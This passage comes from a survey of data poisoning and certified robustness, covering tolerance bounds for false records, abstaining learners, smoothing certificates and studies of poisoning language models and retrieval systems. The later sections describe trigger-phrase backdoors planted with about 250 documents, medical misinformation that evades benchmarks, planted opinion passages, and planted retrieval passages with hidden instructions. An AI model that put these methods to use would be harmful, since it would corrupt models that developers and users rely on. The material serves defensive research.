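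If δ is 0.01, one can pair the records from the two worlds so that each pair matches 99 per cent of the time. Among 50 pairs, the chance of any mismatch is then at most 50 per cent. If every pair matches, the data are the same in both worlds and the learner cannot tell them apart. More generally, n records can change the probability of an answer by at most nδ, so with δ at 0.01 a learner needs at least 90 records to raise that probability by 90 percentage points.

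An adversary can use the same pairing. It takes a file of 10,000 records from the first world and replaces each one with its partner from the second. Only about 100 records change, but the file is now exactly what the second world would have produced, so no learner can tell the difference. A learner therefore needs at least about 1/δ records, and an adversary can mislead it by changing at most about δN records in a file of N, which is consistent with the conjecture.

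Wang and colleagues apply this argument to classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds around unknown centres. The correct class for an input is the one with the nearest centre, and the adversary shifts the second-nearest cloud until its centre is closer. If there are ten classes of 1,000 records each, and the second-nearest centre is a tenth of a standard deviation farther from the input than the nearest, the adversary must change about 40 of the 10,000 records.

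### Where the proof stops

Wang and colleagues present the conjecture as proved for the bird names, for the bell-shaped classes, and for a task in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated and can only be memorised. But their results on clean data give only a minimum for n. To prove that the tolerance is at most about N/n, they also need a maximum, because a larger n makes N/n smaller. A maximum is easy to find for the bird names, since 230 photographs are enough, and the memorising task works the same way. The bell-shaped classes are harder, because no single record settles which centre is closer.

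The two figures can be far apart even for a simple majority vote. Suppose 51 per cent of borrowers just like the applicant repay and 49 per cent default. A majority vote needs about 4,100 of their records to favour "repaid" with 90 per cent probability. With a million such records, N/n is about 240, but "repaid" leads by about 20,000 votes, so an adversary has to add about 20,000 false defaults to reach a tie. If the adversary only needs to succeed half the time, as the formal conjecture requires, it still has to add about 10,000 on average.

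The gap widens as the true split gets closer to even. The vote is a counterexample to the conjecture if the constant in "on the order of N/n" has to be the same for every task. If the constant may depend on the task, the conjecture can still hold, but it predicts much less. N/n seems about right when a few records settle the answer, as with the bird names, and too low when each record is only weak evidence. The general conjecture still appears to be unproved.

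Suya and colleagues point out that n is usually unknown and hard to determine in practice. They add that the conjecture can be too pessimistic when adversaries can only add records and want to raise the overall error.

### Learning from fewer records

If the conjecture is right, halving the data a learner needs should roughly double a dataset's tolerance for false data. Wang and colleagues tested this with votes among models trained on separate parts of the data. They trained the models on randomly altered copies of the images (data augmentation), with stronger alterations than Levine and Feizi had used. The new models were about as accurate as the old ones when trained on half as many images on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as many on the traffic signs.

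The defender could therefore divide the same data among more models without making each one less accurate. At similar levels of certified accuracy, the number of changes the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

These gains are larger than those from most refinements of the vote. Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement, though, because Wang and colleagues also trained the new models for three to five times as many passes through the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. The experiment supports the advice to look for learners that need less data, but it can't confirm the conjectured upper limit, since a better defence might still exceed it.

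### When the answer is certain to be right

The conjecture is about the best any learner can do, but a lender also wants to know which answers to trust. Balcan and colleagues' robustly-reliable learner guarantees that an answer is correct if the true rule is in a chosen class and the adversary has corrupted no more than a stated share of the records.

Suppose the lender is sure that borrowers repay if their income is above some threshold and default otherwise, but doesn't know the threshold. In a file of 1,000 records, everyone who earns more than 30,000 has repaid and everyone else has defaulted. An applicant earns 45,000, and 200 of the borrowers earn between 30,000 and 45,000. Any threshold that makes this applicant a defaulter also contradicts those 200 records, so the lender can be certain he will repay unless at least 200 records are false. If only five borrowers had incomes between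 an applicant's and 30,000, the prediction would be certain only if at most four records were false.

An adversary can weaken the guarantee without causing a wrong answer. If it relabels 100 of the 200 repayments as defaults, a threshold of 30,000 and one just above 45,000 each misclassify 100 records. A learner that allows for 100 false records then has to abstain, because either threshold could be right. The same learner can still guarantee the answer after any 99 replacements, because the wrong threshold would conflict with at least 101 records.

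Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee more than this, because any rule in the class that fits the file within the allowed number of errors could be the true one. They check whether two such rules disagree about the applicant by adding many copies of the applicant's case to the training data with one label, retraining, and then doing the same with the other label. They also extend the method to tasks where no rule in the class is perfect even on clean data. In those tasks, the learner can make a mistake, but only if every rule with a low error would make it too.

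### Why flexible models need a penalty

The threshold example works because the class of rules is narrow. If the lender allows any number of income bands, the class includes a rule under which everyone above 30,000 repays except people who earn exactly what this applicant earns. That rule fits all 1,000 records, so the learner has to abstain.

Blum and Saless avoid this by giving each rule a complexity score, with higher scores for more contrived rules. The user sets b, the number of false records to allow for. The learner returns an answer and a complexity limit, and the answer is correct if at most b records are false and the true rule scores below the limit.

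One of their examples has a single feature, and a rule's complexity is the number of times its answer switches between positive and negative as the feature increases. A rule needs at least seven switches to fit the whole dataset. For one new case, the learner gives these answers.

| False records allowed for | Answer | Fewest switches in a rule that fits | Answer is correct if the true rule has fewer than |
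|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive | 7 | 9 switches |
| 2 | positive | 3 | 5 switches |
| 4 | positive | 1 | 3 switches |
| 5 | positive | 1 | 2 switches |
| 6 | abstains | 1 | – |
| 7 | negative | 0 | 1 switch |

The more false records a user allows for, the simpler they must assume the true rule is to get an answer. Allowing for seven changes the answer, because the learner can then discard every positive record that contradicts the rule "always negative". The guarantee therefore depends on the user's judgement of how many records are false and how complex the true rule is, since the data can't determine either.

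Another of their complexity measures, which suits the lender's search for similar borrowers, treats a rule as simple if its answer stays the same over a wide area around the applicant. Suppose the lender allows for two false records, and the third-nearest repayment is at distance 4 while the third-nearest default is at distance 9. At least one of the three nearest repayments must be genuine, so if the true answer is the same everywhere within, say, distance 5 of the applicant, it must be "repaid". This requires no assumption about the rest of the data.

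Blum and Saless allow the adversary only to add records. A false record can't remove any of the mistakes that a wrong rule already makes, so the adversary can never add to the rules the learner must consider. Its best strategy against such a learner is to add nothing. In the threshold example, the guarantee would hold for any 199 additions, compared with 99 replacements.

They also calculate how much data the guarantee requires when complexity means the number of switches. If the true rule has c switches, and there are enough cases on both sides of each one, the guarantee covers all but a share ε of future cases once the number of true records reaches about

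(b + 1) × c/ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Without false records this is c/ε, and allowing for nine false records takes ten times as much data. The tolerable number therefore grows in proportion to the dataset, as in the lethal dose conjecture, with c/ε in the role of n.

Some of these learners are also fast. For several complexity measures, Blum and Saless show how to update the guarantee for a new case without retraining. But for a measure based on the margin across the whole dataset, the problem is NP-hard with three or more possible answers.

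### How fast the budget may grow

Gao and colleagues ask when more data can fully overcome targeted poisoning. A class of rules is usually called learnable if, for every distribution of cases that some rule in the class fits perfectly, enough records will bring the error below any chosen level with high probability. They require this to hold even when an adversary sees each test case before replacing up to b of the m training records.

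They prove that this is possible for every class that is learnable without an adversary, as long as b/m approaches zero as the dataset grows. A budget of √m meets this condition. It allows 100 false records among 10,000 (1 per cent) and 1,000 among a million (0.1 per cent).

If the adversary can't predict the learner's random choices, the learner can simply train on a random sample of √(m/b) records, where m is the total number of records and b is the number of false ones. With a million records and 100 false ones, the sample has 100 records, and the chance that it contains a false one is at most 1 per cent. This wastes nearly all the data, but if b stays fixed as m grows, the sample grows and the chance that it contains a false record falls.

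If the adversary knows the random choices, it can corrupt the sample directly. In that case, Gao and colleagues use a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, which also provides certificates. However, the combined rule may not belong to the original class. For instance, a vote among linear classifiers usually isn't linear.

If an adversary can corrupt a fixed share of the data, collecting more may not help. Gao and colleagues show that for linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin, there are distributions on which such an adversary can push the expected error towards 100 per cent. This is consistent with the work of Balcan and colleagues, whose learner can guarantee answers when a fixed share of the records is false. Their guarantee covers only cases on which all the well-fitting rules agree, and on an unfavourable distribution there may be hardly any such cases.

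Having many features can make a distribution unfavourable. Suppose the records are spread evenly over a sphere of radius one, and the boundary is a flat cut through its centre. With d features, a typical case lies only about 1/√d from the boundary, so a small rotation of the boundary is enough to put the case on the other side. This rotation changes the correct label of about 3 per cent of the records with 100 features, and about 0.3 per cent with 10,000. If an adversary relabels those records, the dataset fits the rotated boundary perfectly. Gao and colleagues prove that, for this distribution, learning a linear classifier is possible only if the budget becomes negligible compared with m/√d.

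## What happens when false data keep arriving after the first prediction?

These budgets all apply to a dataset that is complete before training begins. But a lender receives new loans every week and updates its model, so someone who sends false records can look at the latest predictions before choosing the next record. Even if the share of false records stays constant, their number grows as the dataset does.

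In a plain vote, the growing number does no harm if the share is low enough. Suppose 60 per cent of some type of borrower repay, and the lender predicts the majority outcome among all records of that type so far. If a share ε of the N records are false defaults, the expected lead of "repaid" is

0.2(1 − ε)N − εN = (0.2 − 1.2ε)N.

This is positive as long as ε is below one sixth.

| Records so far | False records at 10% | Lead | False records at 20% | Lead |
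|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 20 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 200 | −40 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 2,000 | −400 |

If 10 per cent of incoming records are false defaults, the prediction becomes harder to overturn as records accumulate. After 10,000 records, another 799 false defaults arriving at once would not change it. If the share is 20 per cent, the prediction is wrong, and more data of the same kind make the error harder to correct.

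Many systems drop old records because borrowers and economies change. If the lender counts only the latest 100 records, the clean lead stays around 20 however long the lender has been in business. Each false default pushes out the oldest record, which is a repayment six times in ten, so it reduces the lead by 1.2 votes on average. The prediction therefore tolerates about 16 false defaults in a row, and a 17th reverses it. Even if all 100 records were repayments, it would tolerate only 49. The advantage of dropping old records is that the attack has no effect once 100 true records have arrived after it, because they replace all the false ones.

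With a sliding window, a sender who can see the lead can also wait until it is small. The lead varies by chance, and about 6 per cent of the time it is four votes or fewer even with no false records present. At such a moment, the sender needs about four false defaults instead of 17. The tolerance on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to the lowest tolerance in a year.

### Bounds against a sender who watches

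Most certificates assume that the adversary corrupts the data once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for an adversary who sees the model after every update. Each new record is false with probability ε, and the adversary chooses the contents of the false records from a permitted region. The certificate gives an upper bound on the model's average loss over an indefinitely long run.

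The proof attaches a score λ(θ) to every possible state θ of the model. If the run has settled into a steady pattern, the score's rises and falls cancel out over time, so adding the expected change in score to the loss at each step leaves the average the same. That average can't exceed the largest value the sum can take, which gives

average loss ≤ the maximum of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where ℓ is the loss, θ′ is the state after one more record, and the maximum covers every state and every permitted false record. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, and a computer can search for a choice that gives a low one.

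For example, suppose a lender estimates the average monthly payment by keeping 99 per cent of the old estimate and adding 1 per cent of each new payment. True payments average $400, the lender rejects anything above $700, and 5 per cent of records are false. Let the loss be the estimate's excess over $400, and let λ be 100 times that excess. Each update shrinks the excess by 1 per cent, which lowers λ by exactly the loss, so the two cancel. This leaves only the effect of the false payments, which is at most 0.05 × $300, or $15. The estimate therefore can't average more than $415, whatever the sender sees and however it times the payments.

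Watching the estimate does help the sender if the loss is the squared error, because the sender can then push the estimate further in whichever direction it has already drifted. Bose and colleagues handle this case with a quadratic λ. They also cover linear classifiers, and compute certificates for false shares of 1 to 5 per cent on pairs of image classes. All the attacks they tried did less damage than the certified limits. They also studied a model trained on human ratings to score chatbot answers for helpfulness, and found that a poor choice of learning rate and penalty left it open to attack.

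The penalty in Bose and colleagues' classifiers works much like a window, since it slightly reduces the influence of old records at every update. Tuning it therefore lets them trade accuracy on clean data against robustness. Their limit is on an average over time, and a low yearly average can include a week with many false records, so the limit doesn't give a number of false records that any one prediction can tolerate.

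### Learners that may decline to answer

A learner that may abstain can sometimes withstand an unlimited number of injected cases. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a sequence of T cases. At each step, an adversary either injects a case or lets a natural one be drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner predicts or abstains, and then sees the label. Its error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on natural cases. Abstentions on injected cases don't count, but the learner is never told which cases were injected.

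The condition is that every label is correct. An injected applicant is contrived, but the outcome on his record is true.

Suppose borrowers repay if their income is above an unknown threshold. So far, the highest income among defaulters is 30,000 and the lowest among repayers is 45,000. An adversary can keep sending applicants from inside this gap, and a learner that must answer can be wrong every time. If the learner abstains inside the gap, it never makes a mistake, and it rarely abstains on natural applicants. After n natural applicants, the next one can fall in the gap only if he is the closest so far on his side of the threshold, which has a probability of at most about 2/n. Over T natural applicants, this adds up to at most about 2 ln T abstentions on average, or 18 in 10,000 cases. The adversary's applicants can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this bound.

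This rule abstains too often when the possible patterns are more complicated. If borrowers in several separate income bands might default, an undiscovered band could lie almost anywhere, so a learner that predicts only when certain may abstain forever. It does better to predict "repaid" for an applicant whose nearest neighbours in income on both sides repaid. This prediction is sometimes wrong, but each mistake reveals a band, and the number of bands is limited.

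Goel and colleagues extend the idea to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. If the learner knows the distribution of natural cases, it can calculate how much freedom each answer would leave among the remaining rules. It abstains if both answers would leave a lot of freedom, and otherwise predicts the answer that would leave more. Each mistake then removes at least 40 per cent of the freedom. The expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log T, with at most 6d abstentions on natural cases.

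The guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know the distribution. For classes of VC dimension one, Goel and colleagues could only limit the combined error to the order of √(T log T). Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, for at least one such class, no learner can do much better.

The adversary splits 10,000 cases into 100 blocks of 100. One block, chosen at random, contains natural cases, and the adversary fills the others with cases that look just as natural. In each block, about one case in 100 has the less common label, and the learner can't tell which until it has seen the answer. If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the case was natural, which makes the abstention an error. If it predicts the common label, the chance of a mistake is also on the order of 1 in 100. Over all T = 10,000 cases, the expected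 number of errors is therefore on the order of √T, or 100.

For richer classes, Edelman and Goel look for "robust witnesses", small sets of labelled examples that certify a new prediction and still certify it after the adversary adds any correctly labelled cases. The learner keeps a running total of the remaining uncertainty about small groups of past cases. It predicts an answer only if being wrong would lower this total by at least α, and abstains otherwise. Each case can raise the total by only a limited amount, which limits the number of mistakes. A larger α means fewer mistakes but more abstentions.

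They apply this to a class that suits a lender who knows two features of each applicant and can separate repayers from defaulters with a straight line. In this class, a witness consists of two earlier applicants, and the certificate records which one the true rule would score higher. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except in the first row.

| Class of rules, distribution unknown | Limit on combined error | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
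|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2 ln T | 18 | 28 |
| Any class of VC dimension one | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| Straight line, two features | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| The same, by an older kind of certificate | T^(4/5) | 1,585 | 63,096 |

In every row the error becomes a negligible share of the cases as T grows, even if most of the cases are injected. This is surprising for the straight line, because Avrim Blum and co-authors showed in 2021 that correctly labelled planted records can defeat any learner of that class when it has to answer one targeted case. But in a sequence the planted records also count as cases, so an adversary who plants 500 of them to cause one mistake has hardly raised the total error. Edelman and Goel leave the question open for three or more features.

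All of this depends on correct labels. If one false record shows a default at an income of 60,000, no threshold fits the lender's file, so the learner has no rule to predict with. The learner can tolerate no false labels unless it allows for some number of them, as Balcan and colleagues do for a fixed dataset. Carolin Heinzler published results for noisy labels in 2025, but for most classes the theory doesn't yet cover a sender who lies.

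### How many documents corrupt a language model?

Large language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, and developers keep collecting more from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe attacks on this data by the share an adversary controls. For a large model, even a tenth of a per cent is an implausible amount of text for an adversary to control.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share is the right measure. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents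 into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also trained some smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each setting, which made 72 models in total.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

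| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was no harder to corrupt. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning). For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

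This seems hard to reconcile with the lethal dose conjecture, in which tolerance grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. But the conjecture is about the most false data that the best possible learner can tolerate, and ordinary training may tolerate far less.

The trigger probably explains much of the result. No genuine document contains it, so clean text provides no direct evidence about what should follow it, however much is added. In the lender's terms, the adversary has invented a type of applicant with no true records, so the few false records are the only ones of that type. By contrast, someone who wants a model to repeat a myth about vaccines has to overcome the influence of accurate pages about vaccines, and a larger dataset contains more of those. The result with 250 documents is therefore weak evidence about how many it takes to change what a model asserts in ordinary use.

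Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### False claims in ordinary use

In the *Nature Medicine* paper *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a standard training dataset with generated medical misinformation. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful output by 4.8 per cent. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the corruption.

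The 2,000 articles are eight times as many documents as in the backdoor study, for a much weaker effect. Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, assuming the effect depends on the share of false articles in the training data. If it depends on their number instead, 2,000 would still be enough. They didn't test this at different sizes.

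Newer experiments allow a rough comparison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short planted passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models, trained without the planted passages, did so 52 to 55 per cent of the time before further training.

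They report planted tokens as a share of the training data. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so multiplying that share by 40 and by the number of parameters gives the approximate number of planted tokens. The last two columns give the shift in percentage points, before and after training the model to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before | Shift after |
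|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens shifted by broadly similar amounts, although one was trained on about ten times as much other text. This suggests that, for some opinions too, the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data. The evidence is limited because model size changed along with the amount of data, and there were only three pairs of companies. Most web pages also don't compare Boeing with Airbus, so little of the other text may have contradicted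 the planted passages. The results could be different for well-documented facts.

Instruction training removed most of the shift in the larger models. At the highest planted share, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. If that trend continues at larger sizes, planted opinions may matter less in a finished assistant than in the raw model, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

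Only a small fraction of the documents someone sends also reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated this fraction for web comments by simulating them in copies of crawled pages. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 72 per cent of those comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of the remainder passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13 per cent, so getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. The estimate is based on one openly documented set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

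### When the share does matter

The share of bad text seems to be the better measure for a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training tokens without any target and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase approximately followed a power law, Cεᵃ, whose non-integer exponent a changed with model size and training length.

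The fractional exponent is unexpected. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss, where small changes to the parameters leave the loss nearly unchanged. If a share ε of false data moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, the loss rises in proportion to ε², so a tenfold cut in the share should make the increase in loss a hundred times smaller. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the loss is smooth enough and curves upward in every direction from the minimum.

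Halder and colleagues then show how extreme values can break the rule. In a simplified regression, the learner clips large values. A higher clipping level keeps more of the useful information in rare true records but also gives false records more influence. If the probability of a value above t falls as t⁻⁴, the damage at the best clipping level scales as the false share raised to the power 1.5 when data are plentiful, and 0.67 when the number of features grows in step with the data. Cutting the false share tenfold then reduces the damage by a factor of about 32 in the first case but only about 5 in the second. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

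### True data that strengthen false data

Adding true records can make a trained model less accurate, though it never hurts the correct answer in a plain vote. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled digits of other classes. When they put the patch on test digits from those other classes, the model classified 9.8 per cent of them as sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

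The researchers found the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They instructed a copy of the model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

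Suppose, for example, that all the false records describe car loans from one broker and show defaults. A model could attribute the defaults to car loans, the broker or both. If genuine records of car loans from other brokers then arrive, and most of those loans were repaid, the broker is the only explanation left.

Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model of this kind. The trait is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task, b is the weight on the trigger, and the 3 makes the task the stronger signal. The false data require 3a + b = 1. A penalty on large weights favours the solution with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the trigger alone has little effect. Clean data for the same task add the requirement 3a = 0, so b must be 1 and the trigger now produces the whole trait.

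The effect still requires a minimum number of false examples. In an experiment with old-fashioned bird names, 600 examples mixed with 20,000 clean ones made a model answer like someone from the nineteenth century 77 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. With only 100 in a dataset of the same size, it did so 8 per cent of the time. The clean data also have to resemble the false data, and unrelated text weakens the effect. Even so, the result of Clarke and colleagues undermines the natural approach of auditing incoming data by training on each new batch separately and checking whether the model misbehaves. A batch can pass that test and still cause misbehaviour once it is combined with the other data.

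### Passages planted for a single question

When a system retrieves documents to answer questions, a false document can affect its answers without retraining. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five passages for each target question in databases of millions of texts. The language model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time.

A large database offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. In the main experiments it read five, so all five could be planted, just as all the neighbours in a nearest-neighbour vote can be false records.

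Most systems give the model all the passages together, and a passage with hidden instructions can override the rest, as happened in experiments by Shen and colleagues. RobustRAG prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately, then combining the answers in a way that limits the effect of any one passage.

One version counts keywords. Suppose the system answers separately from each of ten passages, keeps any keyword that appears in at least four answers, and uses those keywords to write its final answer. If the right keyword appears in six answers, replacing two passages leaves it in at least four. To add a false keyword that appeared in none of the answers, an adversary would have to plant four passages. The system therefore keeps the right keyword and excludes the false one after any two replacements. A full certificate also has to cover keywords near the cut-off, because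 the adversary can add or remove them, which may change the final answer.

Another version averages the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word. Replacing one of ten passages can lower the leading word's average by at most 0.1 and raise a rival's by at most 0.1, so a lead of 0.35 survives one replacement but may not survive two. The same calculation applies to every word of the answer. When the lead is too small, the proof must cover each continuation the adversary could cause, so long answers are harder to certify than short ones.

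Isolating passages from one another reduces accuracy because the model can't combine facts from them. This may be why RobustRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval when Shen and colleagues tested both without an attack.

Planted passages usually affect only the questions they match. At five passages per question, changing the answers to 100 unrelated questions takes about 500 passages. Deleting those passages restores the original answers, but deleting 250 bad documents from a training set doesn't change a model already trained on them.

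## How do these measures compare with methods for adversarial examples and noisy labels?

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and change the new input. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model answer wrongly. The model doesn't change, so researchers measure its robustness by the input margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model answers differently. Research on noisy labels deals with false training records, but it usually assumes that they arise by chance. Researchers in both fields use the terms "margin", "robustness" and "guarantee", so readers can easily mistake their figures for a tolerance.

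### The distance to a different answer

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) measures input margins by searching for the closest point to an input at which a network gives two classes the same score. The search covers each other class in turn and keeps the smallest distance. A better search might find a closer point, so the result is an upper bound on the input margin.

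A lower bound requires a limit, called a Lipschitz constant K, on how fast the model's score can change. With two possible answers, if the score is S away from the point where the answer changes, the input must move a distance of at least S/K before the answer can change. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.3 above a lender's cut-off and changes by at most 0.02 for every 1,000 of income. His income must change by at least 15,000 before the answer can change. The rule for false votes also divides a margin by the largest possible pull, but here the pull comes from moving the input.

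Multiplying the limits of a neural network's layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but the product can be far larger than necessary. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if the network never stretches any distance that much. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from layers that never increase distances, so K is one.

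### Smoothing the input

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction's robustness without examining the model's layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) introduced the version that uses Gaussian noise.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Let the model classify all the copies.
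3. Give the most common answer.

If the model gives the winning answer with probability P₁ and the runner-up with probability P₂, the smoothed answer cannot change within a distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With only two answers, the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(P₁).

The two-answer formula can be derived from a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance r from the input, a noisy copy stays on the original side with probability Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to P₁ and solving for r gives the formula. For a given P₁, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the certificate also holds for boundaries of other shapes.

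| Copies with the winning answer | Certified distance, σ = 0.25 | Certified distance, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 1.55 |

More noise increases the certified distance only if the model can still classify the noisy copies correctly. The distances are also small in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the photograph, changes each value by 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps.

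Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so the certificate uses a cautious estimate of P₁ from a sample. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes up to 100,000 copies per image and over 1,500 hours of graphics-card time. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the sample shows with 99.9 per cent confidence only that P₁ is at least 99.993 per cent, which limits the certified distance to about 3.8σ. *RRISE* reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities, then calibrating its predictions so that the certified distances hold with high probability.

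*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* applies the same reasoning to training labels, so its certificates give the number of false labels a prediction can tolerate instead of a distance.

### Proofs and attacks today

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks are still the leading ways to certify predictions when distance is measured as above, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee is statistical. Lipschitz networks give exact guarantees without sampling. Until recently, however, most had no more than 32 million parameters, and they did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters and report certified accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at a distance of one,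 with accuracy still improving as the networks grew.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims a much larger improvement, but that claim needs more caution. The paper measures distance differently, by adding up the absolute changes to all the values in an image. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 84.3 per cent at a distance of 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at 3, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best older method in its comparison. But the new method calculates the effect of noise from a straight-line approximation of the network near the input. Unless something limits the error of that approximation, the figures may not be guarantees in the same sense as the older ones.

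Many defences have no certificate, and researchers test them only by attacking them. Hu and colleagues warn that a model that passes current tests may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks developed later. A failed attack on an input therefore doesn't prove that every attack would fail, just as a failed search for records that overturn a prediction doesn't prove that none exist.

### A wide margin with no tolerance

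A large input margin doesn't imply a large tolerance to false records. Suppose two lenders each have records of 500 borrowers who repaid and 500 who defaulted. Each lender predicts "repaid" for anyone whose income is above a threshold, and chooses the threshold that misclassifies the fewest past borrowers. If a range of thresholds ties for the fewest, the lender takes the middle of the range.

| | First lender | Second lender |
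|---|---|---|
| Highest income among defaulters | 20,000 | 39,990 |
| Lowest income among repayers | 60,000 | 40,010 |
| Threshold | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Applicant's income | 55,000 | 41,000 |
| Input margin | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Past repayers between the threshold and the applicant | 0 | 200 |
| Tolerance to added records | 0 | 199 |

The first applicant could misstate his income by almost 15,000 without changing the lender's prediction. But one false record of a defaulter who earned 59,000 moves the threshold to 59,500, and the lender then predicts that the applicant will default. No true record contradicts the false one, because none shows an income between 20,000 and 60,000.

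The prediction for the second applicant changes if he earns just over 1,000 less. But a threshold above his income would misclassify the 200 repayers who earn less than he does. An adversary therefore needs 200 false defaults at his income to make the higher threshold fit as well as the current one.

For these lenders, the input margin is a distance in income, while the tolerance depends on the number of true records within that distance. Adding a million true borrowers who earn less than 20,000 or more than 60,000 would change neither the first applicant's input margin nor their tolerance.

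### False training data can shrink the input margin

False training data can affect both measures, although they are different. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, studied an attack meant to reduce certified distances. The attacker makes small changes to training images of one class without changing their labels.

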